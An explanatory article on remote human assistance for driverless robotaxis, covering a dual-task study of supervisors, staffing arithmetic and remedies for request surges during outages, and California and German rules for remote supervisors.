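Participants handled each request both by itself and while doing a memory task. In the memory task, they heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version).

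Schrank and colleagues expected the memory task to slow participants in both accepting and resolving requests. They report that participants still resolved the requests quickly and had sufficient situation awareness. But even a small slowdown could matter in a busy control centre. If the extra load lengthened replies in the queue example from 30 seconds to 36, the twelve assistants could answer only 1,200 requests an hour instead of 1,440.

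Participants had instructions to put the car ahead of the memory task, which stood in for other work, such as a request from a second car. Each trial included only one request, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave with fifty cars waiting.

### Ways to prevent a backlog

The table shows the effect of several remedies on a hypothetical surge of 4,000 requests an hour, with enough assistants that they are busy no more than about 70% of the time.

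| Remedy | Requests per hour | Assistants needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff only | 4,000 | 48 | Most have little to do on a normal day |
| Cars settle three in four questions themselves | 1,000 | 12 | Fewer human checks in unusual conditions |
| One answer covers five cars | 800 | 10 | A wrong answer affects five cars |
| Half the cars park | 2,000 | 24 | Fewer rides, and the cars need somewhere to park |
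| Separate monitors | 4,000 | 48, plus 143 monitors | Monitors find problems but don't answer requests |

Grouping works only for the part of a question that the cars have in common. An assistant can confirm once that a traffic light is out, and every car approaching it can use the answer. But each car has to check for itself whether the intersection is clear, because that changes from moment to moment. A grouped question may also take longer to answer. Twelve assistants handling 800 grouped questions an hour would fall behind if replies averaged more than 54 seconds.

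Sharing staff between cities reduces the need for extra people but does not eliminate it. If a quarter of the cars are in a blacked-out city and request help four times as often as usual, total requests rise by 75%. A team that is normally busy 70% of the time would then have about 20% more work than it could handle. After the hearing, The Voice of San Francisco quoted Supervisor Bilal Mahmood as saying that Waymo should be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". The extra workers would need training beforehand, and Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request.

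Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its assistants are in real time, and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Reducing the fleet is the most dependable way to cut the number of questions assistants receive, provided that the company does it before cars get stuck. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm and paused the service at about 11 a.m., but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down.

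During a power cut, the most promising combination is to have the cars share that the traffic lights are out and keep the remote assistants for exceptions, such as an officer directing traffic. This requires cars that can recognise the exceptions and an early warning, since 55 minutes passed between the surge in December and the suspension of the service.

### Legal duties

German law calls the person responsible for a highly automated vehicle its Technical Supervisor. Schrank and colleagues list the supervisor's duties: approving alternative manoeuvres, switching off automated driving when necessary, assessing the vehicle's signals about its condition, and contacting passengers after an emergency stop. The vehicle must be able to stop safely without help, and the supervisor's intervention must not be time-critical. These requirements protect passengers if the supervisor responds slowly,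 but a safely stopped car can still block an ambulance.

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and that the rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff.

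The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would cover where assistants work, their qualifications, signal delays and reporting. California's 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to questions cars send to assistants.
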